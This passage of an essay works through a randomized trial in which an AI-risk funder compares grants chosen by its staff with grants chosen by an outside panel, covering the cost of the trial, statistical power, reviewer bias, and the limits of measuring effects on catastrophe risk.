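Chance alone would nearly always produce between 7 and 18 shared picks, so 26 would show far more agreement between the panel and staff than chance would explain. It wouldn't show why they agreed, since both might have recognised good projects or liked well-written applications.

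If staff and the panel each chose 50 projects and 26 were on both lists, the funder would pay for those 26, 12 of the 24 chosen only by staff, and 12 of the 24 chosen only by the panel. The total would be 50 however many picks they shared. At an average of $100,000 a grant, the round would cost $5 million. Twelve of the staff's choices would go unfunded to make room for the panel's, so the trial would redirect $1.2 million, or 0.3% of a $400 million budget.

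The lottery gives reviewers a fair comparison because the 12 staff projects and 12 panel projects that win are random samples of what each group would have funded alone. Reviewers could also check what happened to the 24 projects that lost. If most of them found money elsewhere and did just as well, the funder's grants mattered less than it thought, whether staff or the panel chose them.

The funder should also record its predictions before the round. When GiveWell paid for the IDinsight survey, it estimated a 35% chance that the results would lead at least four staff members to change one of their weights by a quarter or more. An AI risk funder could predict how many applications the panel and staff would both pick. It could also test the dilution argument by including 40 applications about everyday harms from AI among the 200. A panel with no preference for or against them would pick about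 ten, and the funder could compare the panel's actual number with the staff's.

One round would include too few projects to reliably detect small differences. If ratings on a ten-point scale typically varied by two points from project to project, a gap of less than about 1.7 points between the two groups of 12 could easily be due to chance. Four rounds would lower that threshold to about 0.8 points. Reviewers might also guess who picked a project, or share the staff's tastes because they come from the same field. The funder could ask reviewers to guess and check whether they did better than chance, and have a second group from outside the field rate the same results.

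Ratings would also miss much of the value of long shots. If one project in 50 were a great success, a group of 12 projects would have only about a 21% chance of including one. The group chosen with better judgment could easily get the lower average rating, and the reviewers would have no way to know that this had happened.

The funder could not test whether its grants made an AI catastrophe less likely, however many rounds it ran. Suppose the 50 projects together lowered the chance of a catastrophe from 1% to 0.99%. With or without the grants, there would be about a 99% chance that no catastrophe happened, so nobody could observe the difference. Reviewers could see whether a project finished its work, whether other researchers or companies used the results and whether anyone was harmed. But to judge which of these outcomes make a catastrophe less likely, they would have to rely on the same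 specialists' theories that staff had used to choose the projects.
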